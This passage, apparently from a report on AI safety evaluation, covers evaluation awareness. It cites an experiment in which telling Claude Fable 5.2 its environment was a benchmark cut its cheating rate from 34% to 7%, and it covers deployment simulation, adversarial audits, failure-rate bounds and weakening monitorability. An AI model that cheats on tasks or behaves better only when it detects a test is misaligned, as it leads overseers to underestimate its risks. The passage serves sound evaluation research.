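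A small experiment with Anthropic's models found a larger effect from a single sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The larger effect may be compatible with the earlier finding, because the line also hints at what the benchmark measures. The result comes from one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds, a tester who included the line would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats without it by a factor of about five.

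More realistic tests are one remedy. OpenAI uses deployment simulation to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in realistic conversations, but Eshra and colleagues note that this method loses resolution when the behaviour is very rare. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment.

Real use supplies far more trials than any test. After a billion independent uses without a failure, the zero-failure rule gives a bound of three in a billion for further uses of the same kind. However, a monitor has to recognise the failures. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. This evidence also arrives only after release, so if a single failure would be catastrophic,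 the developer can't use it to decide whether to release the model.
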